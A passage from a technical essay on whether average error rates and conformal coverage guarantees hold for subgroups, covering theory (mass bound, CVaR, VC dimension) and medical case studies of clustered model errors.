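The key step in their proof is that the guarantee must also hold for groups that depend on the response, such as the 10 percent of patients who respond most unusually to the drug, even though no doctor could identify these patients in advance and the hospital never asked for coverage among them. This follows because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. Let $B$ be the group of unusual responders, and consider an invented population with a billion patients from $B$ and a billion from outside it, weighted so that $B$ keeps its true share. Every patient in this population has a unique record, so a list of records picks out exactly the members of $B$. $B$ is therefore defined by inputs alone in the invented population, and the method must cover 95 percent of it there.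 A sample of 1,000 patients from the invented population differs from a sample from the real one only in that the same patient might appear twice, which has a probability of at most about 0.1 percent. A larger invented population makes this probability as small as we like, so the method must cover 95 percent of $B$ in the real population too.

Assume for now that the sets do not vary with the calibration data. If the method missed 10 percent of patients or more, $B$ could consist entirely of missed patients and have no coverage, so the method must miss fewer than 10 percent. Now let $B$ contain every missed patient and enough others to make up 10 percent of the population. The method can miss at most 5 percent of $B$, which is 0.5 percent of all patients. Overall coverage of at least 99.5 percent is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

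Because real sets do vary, a method could also return even wider sets most of the time and an empty set occasionally. The full theorem allows for this:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] \;\ge\; \min_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L(1 - c\alpha p),$$

where $L(1-a)$ is the shortest average length that sets with marginal coverage $1-a$ could have if someone knew the distribution. Setting $c = 1$ gives the 99.5 percent sets, and a smaller $c$ gives a mixture of wider sets and empty ones. Barber and colleagues prove that each of these mixtures has the required coverage in every group, so a developer can nearly attain the lower bound, but only by using marginal coverage in this way. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) accordingly calls such a group guarantee a trivial corollary of ordinary methods like conformal prediction.

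How much this matters depends on how often extreme responses occur. The table gives the lower bound for a drug whose effect varies around a known average. One column assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, and the other assumes heavy-tailed noise (Student's $t$ distribution with two degrees of freedom) scaled to give the same 95 percent interval.

| Smallest group that must have 95% coverage | Marginal coverage needed | Half-width of interval, normal noise | Half-width of interval, heavy-tailed noise |
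|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 9.8 mmHg | 9.8 mmHg |
| 10% of patients | 99.5% | 14.0 mmHg | 32 mmHg |
| 1% of patients | 99.95% | 17.4 mmHg | 102 mmHg |

With normal noise, covering every group that makes up at least 1 percent of patients widens the intervals by 78 percent, which some doctors might accept, but heavy-tailed noise makes the intervals useless. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 1,999 calibration cases to return a finite interval at 99.95 percent coverage.

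### The worst fraction of cases

Another way to look below the average without naming groups is to take the model's average loss over the worst fraction $a$ of cases. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It can be informative when losses vary in size, but with zero-one loss it adds nothing. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. The worst 5 percent are 500 cases, which include all 100 errors, so the CVaR is 20 percent. The worst 0.5 percent are 50 cases, all of them errors, so the CVaR is 100 percent. In general, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show for any deterministic classifier,

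$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{a}\right).$$

This is the mass bound again, with $a$ in place of the group mass. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) reaches the same formula for probability distributions from the standard definition of CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - t,\, 0)\big]}{a} \right\}.$$

When the loss $\ell$ is always 0 or 1, the expression in braces is piecewise linear in $t$ with corners at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, and its minimum is at one of them. It equals $R/a$ at $t = 0$ and 1 at $t = 1$.

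Models A and B from the screening example have the same average risk and therefore the same CVaR, 9.95 percent at $a = 0.1$. An adversary who can reweight single cases picks out the errors, and both models have equally many. Atbir and colleagues' adversary, who could only change the mix of declared groups, gave the two models different results at the same value of $a$, with a worst-mix risk of about 1 percent for A and 5.5 percent for B.

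A developer who selects models by CVaR thus gains nothing, because a model with the fewest errors also has the lowest CVaR. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) notes that when every available model errs on more than a fraction $a$ of cases, they all have a CVaR of 1 and so count as optimal, even if their error rates differ.

The formula can exaggerate the danger to groups. If labels are noisy and every patient has a conditional risk of 1 percent, no group defined by inputs has a risk above 1 percent, although the worst 1 percent of cases are all errors. But data alone can't establish that the risk is this even. In another population, the record might determine the diagnosis, and the model might always be wrong on 1 percent of records, scattered at random. Those records form a group with a risk of 100 percent. If no record occurs twice in a sample, the sample can't show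 whether the errors come from noise or from such a group. So when groups are arbitrary and inputs never repeat, the mass bound is the best limit on group error rates that data alone can support.

### Randomised models and other losses

Zhai and colleagues get around their formula by using randomised models. Suppose five classifiers are each 90 percent accurate and, for every patient, at least four of them are right. The system picks one at random for each patient. Its average accuracy is still 90 percent, but no patient has more than a 20 percent chance of a wrong answer, so the CVaR at $a = 0.1$ falls from 100 to 20 percent.

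In this example, no hospital should pick one of the five at random, because a majority vote would be right on every case. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same errors, so voting helps less. To find a good mixture, Zhai and colleagues repeatedly give more weight to the cases that the existing models get wrong, train another model on the reweighted data, and then choose how often to use each model. On four benchmark datasets, the mixtures did better on the worst-off cases than deterministic models. A patient who would otherwise be certain to get a wrong diagnosis may prefer such a mixture, but randomisation mainly spreads the errors over more people and can't lower the average error by itself.

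The collapse also depends on the loss. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives an example with log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. If one of two outcomes has a true probability of 80 percent, a forecast of 80 percent minimises the average log-loss. An objective that counts only the part of the loss above 0.5, as CVaR does for a suitable fraction $a$, leads to a less confident forecast of about 61 percent. Both forecasts favour the same outcome, so a classifier based on either would make the same errors.

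### Training against an adversary who can reweight any case

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found a similar collapse in a popular method meant to make classifiers robust to changes in the population. The method trains a model against an adversary that can reweight the training cases, provided the new weights stay within a set distance of the old ones. The distance is an $f$-divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

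With zero-one loss, an adversary who reweights the cases can raise the risk only by moving weight from correct cases to errors, so the adversarial risk depends only on the share of cases that are errors. Hu and colleagues prove that, unless the adversary can already drive the risk to 100 percent, one model has a lower adversarial risk than another exactly when it has a lower average risk. Choosing a model by its adversarial risk is then the same as choosing it by its average error.

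In practice, developers train on smoother losses such as cross-entropy. For a broad class of these, Hu and colleagues show that robust training with unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of models still produces a classifier that predicts the most probable label. For binary classifiers and finite data, they show that any solution of the robust problem, meaning a point where small changes to the model no longer help, is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, which may make things worse.

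They trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately. Their remedy is to have the user sort the cases into categories and let the adversary change only the category weights. For one choice of divergence and a small enough budget $\eta$, the adversarial risk becomes

$$R + \sqrt{\eta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g (R_g - R)^2}.$$

The added term measures how unevenly the model's errors fall across the categories. At $\eta = 0.5$, it is zero for model A and raises model B's figure from about 1 to 4.5 percent.

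Hu and colleagues compared the methods in 12 experiments with linear classifiers, measuring each classifier's test error under the worst permitted change in the category weights. Training with categories gave the lowest error in 11 experiments and about the same error as ordinary training in the other. Training against an adversary who could reweight any case beat ordinary training in only two. On a letter-recognition task, training with categories cut the worst-case error from 36.6 to 22.5 percent but raised the average error from 14.3 to 19.3 percent. This protection required the user to declare groups in advance by specifying which categories might change their shares.

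### Limiting the family of groups

For prediction sets, too, most progress has come from restricting what the guarantee covers. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) mentions guarantees for each group or each label, and guarantees in which a function $h$ gives more weight to some inputs than to others. A group corresponds to a function that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, show why the functions have to be limited. If the weighted miss rate stays at or below $\alpha$ for every nonnegative function, the method has conditional coverage, because some function puts all its weight on the inputs where coverage is too low.

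How much a list of groups has to be limited depends on its VC dimension, a measure applied earlier to classes of prediction rules. For groups, it is the size of the largest set of inputs from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2. Given two patients aged 20 and 80, there is a range that contains both, one that contains neither, and one that contains each patient alone. With any three patients, no range contains the youngest and the oldest without the one in between. In a space with $d$ numerical features, balls (all records within some distance of a centre) and half-spaces (all records on one side of a flat boundary) both have a VC dimension of $d+1$.

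The dimension matters because it limits how many different subsets of a sample the groups can pick out. Among 1,000 patients with different ages, age ranges pick out 500,501 different subsets, while the number of all possible subsets has 302 digits. A developer who corrects for testing all 5,151 ranges of whole years between 0 and 100 can certify an error rate of at most 1 percent in a range from 1,149 error-free cases there, compared with 299 for a single range declared in advance.

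Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction sets, restricting the groups helps in some cases and not in others. It doesn't help if the groups can pick out every subset of almost any $2n+2$ inputs, where $n$ is the number of data points. The lower bound is then the same as for all groups of mass $p$, though this result is for a slightly stronger guarantee that covers all exchangeable data. The argument with the invented population now needs only $n+1$ patients from the awkward group $B$ and $n+1$ from outside it, since some permitted group contains exactly those from $B$. For balls, the condition holds when there are at least $2n+1$ features, as in a study with 1,000 patients and 20,000 gene measurements for each.

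Useful sets become possible when the VC dimension is low. Barber and colleagues use the highest threshold that applies to each patient, as in the diabetic smoker example, but leave out groups with too few calibration cases. The resulting sets have the required coverage in every permitted group of mass $p$ or more, under every distribution. When the VC dimension is small compared with $pn/(\ln n)^2$, they are also close to the sets the same rule would give if the distribution were known. If, in addition, the noise is the same at every input and the model's predictions approach the true averages, the intervals approach the narrowest ones possible. The 14.0 mmHg in the table would then shrink towards 9.8. The coverage does not depend on these extra conditions, which affect only the width.

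The theorem on width says little about samples of ordinary size, however. It allows the error level $\alpha$ to shift by a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathcal{G}}\,(\ln n)^2}{p\,n}},$$

where $d_{\mathcal{G}}$ is the VC dimension of the groups and $n$ now counts calibration cases. It doesn't specify the multiple. If the multiple were 1, age ranges with $p = 0.1$ would need ten million cases to bring the shift down to 2.3 percentage points.

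### Inputs that repeat and inputs that resemble each other

*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, lists atoms as one of the exceptions to the theorem about infinite length. If age in whole years is the only input, each of the 101 ages from 0 to 100 can be a declared group. With 758 error-free cases at every age, a developer can certify, at 95 percent confidence, that the model's conditional risk is at most 1 percent at all 101 ages. This per-input guarantee assumes nothing about how risk varies with age, but it requires about 77,000 cases and distinguishes patients only by age.

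Being an atom helps little if the input is rare. An exact record shared by 1 patient in 10,000 is an atom, but there is a 61 percent chance that a sample of 5,000 cases includes nobody with it. Such a sample gives the method no more information about these patients than if their record had probability zero.

A smoothness assumption is more promising for continuous inputs. Suppose the model's conditional risk changes by at most 1 percentage point per year of age, and a developer has certified an average risk of at most 1 percent for patients aged 48 to 52. The conditional risk at age 50 is then at most 3 percent, because it is within 2 points of the risk at every other age in the range. The assumption also excludes the altered populations used as counterexamples in the proofs, because they change the labels at one input but not at its neighbours.

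Lei and Wasserman used this idea for prediction sets. They defined local validity, a guarantee between marginal and conditional coverage that a method can achieve with a finite sample. Under mild regularity conditions, it approaches conditional coverage as the sample grows and the neighbourhoods shrink. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* describes conditional prediction as possible "in a very strong sense" in this limit. A doctor with a fixed number of records still wouldn't know how close the clinic's prediction sets are to conditional coverage.

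This gets much harder as the number of features grows. If ten features vary independently and evenly, and a neighbour must lie within the same tenth of the range on each, only one patient in ten billion is a neighbour. The data can't confirm the smoothness assumption either. A sample of 5,000 random cases would miss an abrupt change in a region of mass 1 in 10,000 with the same 61 percent probability as before.

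### Limiting how unevenly the misses fall

Lee and Ren don't require every input or every group to meet the target. They limit how unevenly the misses can fall. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the prediction set misses the true answer at input $x$. Marginal coverage limits the average of $m(X)$ to $\alpha$, while conditional coverage limits its maximum. Between the two are conditions of the form

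$$\big(\mathbb{E}\,[m(X)^k]\big)^{1/k} \le \alpha,$$

which become stricter as $k$ grows. At $k=1$ this is marginal coverage, and for very large $k$ it is close to conditional coverage.

Even at $k=2$, the left-hand side can't be estimated from outcomes alone when every input occurs once. Suppose one method misses each patient with probability 10 percent, and another always misses the same tenth of patients and never misses anyone else. The left-hand side at $k=2$ is 10 percent for the first method and about 32 percent for the second. But with one response per patient, both methods show misses in 10 percent of cases. Two responses per patient would tell them apart, since the first method would miss both times in 1 percent of patients and the second in 10 percent. Lee and Ren cite earlier work that uses such repeated measurements to control the second moment.

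For ordinary data, the procedure replaces single inputs with neighbourhoods. It draws neighbourhoods at random, assigns two calibration cases to each, and keeps the pairs in which both cases fall inside their neighbourhood. These pairs substitute for two responses from one patient. The procedure then picks the lowest threshold at which the share of kept pairs with two misses, after a small correction, is at most $\alpha^2$. This controls the second moment of the miss rate across neighbourhoods in finite samples, for every distribution. The guarantee is exact for a version of the miss rate that uses an estimate of each neighbourhood's mass.

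Ignoring the error in that estimate, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{miss rate in a random neighbourhood} \ge \varepsilon) \le \left(\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\right)^k.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k=2$, at most a quarter of neighbourhoods have a miss rate of 20 percent or more, where the fraction is taken over calibration samples as well as neighbourhoods. With $k=3$ the limit is one eighth. The one-quarter limit is about averages over neighbourhoods, although Lee and Ren describe it as a statement about coverage given the test input. A patient whose interval is always wrong may be in a neighbourhood with a low miss rate.

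In simulations and on a dataset of abalone measurements, the method tightly controlled the neighbourhood miss rates. Where standard conformal prediction already did well at individual inputs, the method's sets were about as wide as the standard ones. But the method can need a very large amount of data. If each neighbourhood contains 10 percent of the population, only 1 pair in 100 has both cases inside a given neighbourhood. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the correction alone requires about 100 such pairs, so the procedure needs about 20,000 calibration cases to return a finite threshold. If each neighbourhood contains 1 percent of the population, it needs about two million.

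## Whether errors cluster in practice

The mass bound allows all of a model's errors to fall on one small group, and the theorems in the previous section show that data alone can rarely rule this out. How often it happens has to be measured. Any model's errors form a group of inputs, so a claim that errors cluster is meaningful only for groups that someone can describe without looking at the errors, such as patients over 70 or X-rays from one scanner. Much of the detailed evidence comes from medicine, where specialists can sort cases into such groups.

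### Four causes in X-ray data

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied classes that contain several distinct kinds of case under one label. They found performance differences of up to 20 percent on medically important kinds of case. They pointed to rarity, subtle visual signs, inaccurate labels and shortcuts as causes.

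Rarity matters because training to reduce average error gives little weight to rare kinds of cases. In a set of 643 hip fractures, a model detected 98.1 percent overall but only 91.1 percent of cervical fractures, which made up 13 percent of the set. These rates imply about 12 missed fractures, about 7 of them cervical. If the misses had fallen at random, we would expect 1 or 2 to be cervical, and the chance of 7 or more would be less than one in a thousand. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model detected 95.7 percent of the 29 subtrochanteric fractures, which were rarer still, and that rate is not significantly below the overall rate. The model did worse on the 38 subtle fractures, detecting 90.0 percent.

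A second dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labeled "normal" or "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random abnormal image a higher score than a random normal one. The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with surgical hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. Rarity does not explain this gap, because hardware images made up only 11 percent of the abnormal class and degenerative disease 43 percent. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, while joint wear is subtle. The labels were also less accurate for joint disease. When a radiologist reviewed them, only 60 percent of the degenerative cases had the label "abnormal", compared with 85 percent of the hardware cases. The model therefore had many training examples in which a worn joint counted as normal. If the test labels contain the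 same mistakes, part of the measured gap comes from the labels rather than the model.

The most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. About 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain, so a model can score well by detecting the tube, just as a model can recognise a waterbird from the water behind it. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. By contrast, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the MURA gap medically unimportant, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

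The groups can also be defined by features other than the kind of patient or disease. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of ways tissue images vary, including section thickness, stain strength, tissue folds and scanner model. Any of these could define a group in which a model does badly, and few hospitals record them all.

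### Alarms without a pulse signal

Errors can also cluster under a valid certificate. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) worked with 5,037 intensive-care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71 percent of them false. The system lets each alarm sound, silences it or refers it for review. Syed and Yasaei certified, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 5 percent of the silenced alarms are genuine. They divided the data in five ways and trained the model three times on each division, with different random seeds.

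About 6 percent of the alarms had no usable pulse or blood-pressure signal, so the model had only the ECG. The table shows how many genuine alarms were silenced, summed over all runs.

| Certified limit | No usable pulse signal | Complete signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 of 213 (7.5%) | 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) |
| 10% | 53 of 453 (11.7%) | 684 of 9,777 (7.0%) |

The overall rate stayed within the limit for every seed. Among alarms without a pulse signal, the rate exceeded the 5 percent limit for two of the three seeds and the 10 percent limit for all three.

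These counts overstate the evidence because they include the same alarms once for each seed. Dividing by three gives roughly 5 genuine alarms among 71 silenced ones, compared with 2 expected at the rate for complete signals. Chance alone would produce 5 or more about 6 percent of the time. This calculation still somewhat overstates the evidence, because alarms from one recording share a patient and a device. For the worst seed, the 95 percent interval runs from 3.8 to 18.1 percent. However, the gap had the same direction for every seed at both limits. The evidence favours a real gap, but its size is very uncertain.

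The figures also cover only silenced alarms, so they don't show that the system is more likely to silence a genuine alarm when the pulse signal is missing, which is what a patient would want to know. Measuring that would require dividing by the number of genuine alarms in the group instead of the number of silenced alarms.

The calibration samples were too small to certify this group separately. Each had about 1,555 alarms, of which about 93 lacked a pulse signal. At the 5 percent limit, the system silenced a little under a quarter of such alarms, or about 20 per sample, but a single test at 5 percent needs at least 59 silenced alarms without an error. Syed and Yasaei note that the hospital could instead never silence an alarm without a pulse signal, which would leave few extra alarms sounding because there are so few of this kind.

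### Patients with advanced Alzheimer's disease

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of brain and memory measurements one to four years ahead, for 400 people in one Alzheimer's study and 658 in another. They used conformal prediction to put a band around each forecast, and counted a visit as covered only if every measurement fell within its band. For each of eight attributes, such as age, diagnosis and genetic risk, they named the group at highest risk before looking at coverage, because anyone who picks the worst-covered group afterwards will find a gap even if true coverage is equal across groups.

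When one band width was calibrated on the whole population, coverage in the groups at high clinical risk averaged 6.1 percentage points below target (95 percent interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average shortfall across the demographic groups was 0.0 points (interval −1.9 to 1.7), but only because coverage above target in some groups offset shortfalls in others. Coverage fell about 5 points short for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points short for people with at most 12 years of education.

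The abstract reports that population-wide bands gave too little coverage to high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, forecasting model and target. The paper counts coverage as too low when it falls short by more than one point. In the detailed results for one model in one of the studies, the population-wide band falls short by that much in only 6 of 18 combinations. Even if it did so in all 50 others, the total would be 56, so the reported count can't be right. It probably includes failures of bands calibrated separately for each group.

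A population-wide band is too narrow for a group with unusually large forecast errors, however much data there is. Among visits by patients with advanced impairment, coverage was 82.5 percent against a target of 90. This is weak evidence by itself. The band missed 7 of 40 visits where 4 misses were expected, and if true coverage were 90 percent, chance would still produce 7 or more misses about 10 percent of the time. The pattern across 90 larger groups is more convincing, because coverage fell as a group's largest errors grew relative to the population's, with a correlation of −0.83.

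Calibrating a band on the group's own cases fixes this if there are enough of them. For patients with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's, it made coverage much worse. At a target of 95 percent, the population-wide band covered 95.6 percent of their 45 visits, and the separate band covered only 57.8 percent. This happened because, when a group had too few calibration cases for a finite band, Zhong and colleagues used the largest error among those cases instead, which gives coverage of $n/(n+1)$ with $n$ cases, or 80 percent with four.

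They also prove that if a band has error rate $\alpha$ across the population, its coverage in a group of mass $p_g$ can fall below $1-\alpha$ by at most $\alpha(1-p_g)/p_g$. This is the mass bound with $\alpha$ subtracted from both sides.

### Videos on which experts disagree

Under guidelines for gallbladder removal, surgeons should get a clear view of certain structures before clipping anything, so that they don't cut the bile duct by mistake. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that analyzes video of the operation and either confirms this view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. Xiang and colleagues call an insufficient video disputed if one expert thought the view was sufficient. In the training data, 135 of the 495 insufficient videos were disputed.

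The standard calibration is designed to confirm at most 10 percent of insufficient videos. Xiang and colleagues fixed all thresholds in advance and evaluated the test set once. The calibration confirmed 8 of 39 disputed videos, or 21 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, the probability of confirming 8 or more would be 3.7 percent.

Errors cluster here because disputed videos look much like sufficient ones, not because they are rare or because the software relies on a shortcut. Suppose the three experts come from a pool of 20. A video that 9 of the 20 would accept often gets only one vote out of three, so it counts as insufficient, but to good software it looks much like a video that 11 would accept. To confirm as many sufficient videos as possible within a fixed number of false confirmations, the software should confirm the videos with the most support in the pool. The insufficient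 videos it confirms are then mostly disputed ones. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under their model of how panels form, this rule confirms more disputed videos than any other rule with the same average rate.

More accurate software can therefore make the clustering worse. Disputed videos make up 27 percent of insufficient videos, and the average rate weights each kind by its share. If the average stays at 10 percent while better recognition halves the rate for clear videos from 6 to 3 percent, the rate for disputed videos rises from 21 to 29 percent. Across 11 versions of the software, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, but the 95 percent interval for the rank correlation runs from −0.03 to 0.92, so the trend could be due to chance.

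Some of these "errors" may be mistakes by the panel. Under a model that Xiang and colleagues fitted to the votes, a majority of the whole pool would reject only 56 percent of the disputed videos that software like theirs confirms. The other 44 percent would count as correct or as ties. In another dataset, a single lenient annotator accounted for 18 of the 20 disputed cases. A high error rate in a group with uncertain labels can therefore reflect disagreement among experts rather than dangerous software. But a surgeon who relies on an advertised rate of 10 percent should still know that it roughly doubles on cases that divide experts.

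Xiang and colleagues also tested a rule that certifies the rate for disputed videos separately. It confirmed only 2 of the 39, but the share of sufficient videos that it confirmed on time fell from 35 to 10 percent.

### Questions from several subjects

Developers often calibrate language models on questions from many subjects together. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system estimated a lower limit on the probability that the leading answer was right. It gave that answer once the limit was high enough, and passed the question to a person if that never happened.

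The limit comes from earlier debates in which the leading answer had similar support and a similar lead over the runner-up, regardless of the question's subject. If the same level of agreement were right 98 percent of the time in one subject and 80 percent in another, the system would treat debates in both subjects alike, and the limit could be too high for every question in the second.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by assumption, allowing 2 percentage points for everything the two numbers leave out. They checked this allowance with a predictor that uses four numbers, and the average discrepancy among the questions the system answered was close to zero. But if the two extra numbers also only summarise the models' votes, as in their other four-number comparison, the check can't detect a subject in which the models confidently agree on wrong answers.

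Error rates vary between tasks in these data. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, accuracy ranged from 71 to 100 percent across the ten tasks that Wang and colleagues pooled. But the system may pass most of the hard questions to a person, so this range alone doesn't show how errors are distributed among the questions it answers. Finding that out would require counting the system's wrong answers in each task.

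Wang and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee with separate limits for each subject, but a shortage of calibration data is again the obstacle. On one collection with eight subject areas, reducing the calibration set from 5,319 to 1,329 questions cut the share of questions the system answered from 26.8 to 0.1 percent. Splitting the full set by subject would leave about 660 questions for each, so the system would probably pass nearly every question to a person.

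### Gaps that arise by chance

Small groups show large gaps even when a model is equally good on all of them. Suppose a model has an error rate of exactly 10 percent in each of 50 groups, and a developer tests it on 20 cases per group. Any one group has a 4.3 percent chance of showing five or more errors, so the chance that at least one group does is

$$1 - 0.957^{50} \approx 0.89.$$

Some other group will almost certainly show no errors. Comparing the best group with the worst would then show a gap of at least 25 points, even though the model has no true gap between groups.

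The developer can test the suspicious group on fresh cases. Twenty new cases from it would contain two errors on average, the same as twenty from any other group. If fresh cases are hard to get, the developer can divide the permitted failure probability by the number of groups, as in the earlier certificates for declared groups. The hip fracture results hold after this correction. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared nine kinds of fracture, and the probability of so many cervical misses is still below 1 percent when multiplied by nine.

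It's harder to correct for groups that a researcher considered and dropped. An analyst who looks at age, sex, scanner, hospital and every pair of these has searched many groups, even if they report only one. The gaps found by Zhong and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues, who fixed their groups in advance, therefore deserve more weight than gaps of the same size that someone noticed afterwards.

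### How a program searches for weak groups

Subgroup discovery methods search automatically for groups that nobody thought to list in advance. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a version of one such method, DOMINO. A pretrained network, separate from the model under test, turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. DOMINO combines these numbers with the tested model's predictions and sorts the images into clusters, 15 in these experiments, whose members look alike and get similar predictions. A setting $\gamma$ controls how much weight the predictions get. Bissoto and colleagues formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, which protects against clusters that only fit chance patterns in the first set.

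To test the method on groups they already knew about, the researchers added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a pattern of bright lines, and made each more common on images of patients with the disease. A model trained on these images learned to rely on the marks. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed the much larger accuracy gap caused by the tag. The clusters revealed that gap, even though the method had no record of either mark. At least one cluster matched none of the planted groups in accuracy or membership. It may reflect a real weakness that the researchers didn't plant, or it may be a false positive.

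On real images, the search found larger gaps than an analysis by age, sex and other recorded attributes. In a collection of chest X-rays, accuracy was around 90 percent in most clusters but below 60 percent in some. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because the 22,281 test images were split into 15 clusters averaging about 1,485 images each, and at that size random variation alone would produce a gap of only about 3 percentage points between the best and worst clusters.

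Even an accuracy gap too large to be chance may not reveal a hidden type of patient, because the model's own predictions help define the clusters. Suppose a model gives each of a set of borderline images a 55 percent probability of disease, and 55 percent of them do show disease. Its accuracy on them will be 55 percent. A method that groups images by prediction will put these images together and report a weak group, even if no model could do better.

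The most extreme result probably has a similar explanation. Among photographs of skin lesions, the search found a cluster with 721 benign lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5 percent. Labelling every lesion in the cluster malignant would have given an accuracy of 2.3 percent, so the cluster looks like mostly false alarms. When cancer is this rare, even a good classifier produces more false alarms than correct ones. The model may well have caught all or nearly all of the 17 cancers, in which case the low accuracy would mean unnecessary check-ups rather than missed tumours.

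Searches can also miss real groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simpler clustering method on the X-rays they had already studied. It worked well for pneumothorax, where chest drains appeared in 17 percent of the high-error cluster and 84 percent of the low-error one. It failed on MURA, where degenerative joint disease appeared in 12 percent of the high-error cluster and 8 percent of the low-error one. The performance gap for degenerative disease was large, but an analyst comparing the clusters would have had little reason to suspect it.

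Bissoto and colleagues point out that no one has a true list of the hidden groups in real data, so no one can count a method's false finds or misses. The results support using these searches to suggest groups, which a person should then describe in words and test on new cases. In the skin images, the clusters largely matched differences in lesion colour and size, which makes describing them feasible. In the chest X-rays, the clusters matched none of the recorded attributes well, so a hospital would know that some images were a problem but not which patients to warn.

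### Groups that are hard for every model

A confirmed gap may exist because the model neglected the group or because the group is hard for any model, as subtle fractures are by definition. Xiang and colleagues calculate that, under the standard calibration, even software with perfect knowledge of the expert pool would confirm between 17 and 31 percent of the disputed surgical videos.

Retraining with more weight on the weak group can help separate errors caused by training from errors caused by difficult inputs. On the four image tasks that Sohoni and colleagues studied, training for the worst group roughly halved its error rate, so about half of those errors were due to the original training rather than the difficulty of the images. Another way is to have specialists read the same cases. If they miss one subtle fracture in ten, as the model does, the model is no worse than the specialists.

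The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to fix. It matters much less to someone applying an average error rate to her own case, because a patient with a subtle fracture faces the higher risk whatever its cause.

### How to measure clustering across systems

The studies above don't show what share of systems have clustered errors, because researchers tend to look for clustering where they expect it and to publish when they find it. An unbiased estimate would need a sample of systems chosen without regard to their results, a list of groups fixed before anyone sees the errors, and published counts for every group, including those without a gap.

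It would also need a measure that allows for chance. Suppose there are $K$ groups, with $n_g$ test cases and an observed error rate of $\hat R_g$ in group $g$, and let $\bar R$ be the average of these rates. When $K$ is large, the variance of the true group risks is approximately

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \left[(\hat R_g - \bar R)^2 - \frac{\hat R_g(1-\hat R_g)}{n_g - 1}\right].$$

The first term measures how much the observed rates differ, and the second subtracts the variation expected from small samples. In the example with 50 groups of 20 cases, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If the observed rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the true risks would be about $\sqrt{10^2 - 6.7^2} = 7.4$ points. Clustering would count as common if $V$ were clearly above zero for most of the sampled systems, and as rare if $V$ stayed near zero even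 with thousands of cases in each group. A low $V$ would not rule out clustering in groups that aren't on the list.

The choice of test cases can hide clustering. Homeyer and colleagues recommend collecting every case seen at several laboratories over a fixed period, such as a year, and keeping flawed images if similar ones will occur when the product is used. Many datasets are cleaner than this. The alarm data, for example, leave out alarms on which the experts remained uncertain, and the surgical videos suggest that errors may be especially frequent when experts are uncertain.

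When groups are small, these studies also need a lot of data. A researcher would need about 150 different silenced alarms without a pulse signal to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one in the alarm study (7.5 versus 2.9 percent). At the rates in that study, this means collecting about 11,000 alarms, more than twice as many as the dataset contains.

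## How average robustness figures are read as per-input guarantees

The error rates in the previous section came from ordinary patients, alarms and videos. A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may still give a wrong answer after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and call a model robust if small changes don't affect its answers. But calling a model robust can mean at least three different things, only one of which is about a single input.

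A certificate at input $x$ with radius $r$ is a proof that the model gives the same prediction for every input within distance $r$ of $x$. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate with radius $r$ or more. Adversarial risk is the expected loss when an opponent makes the worst permitted change to a random input,

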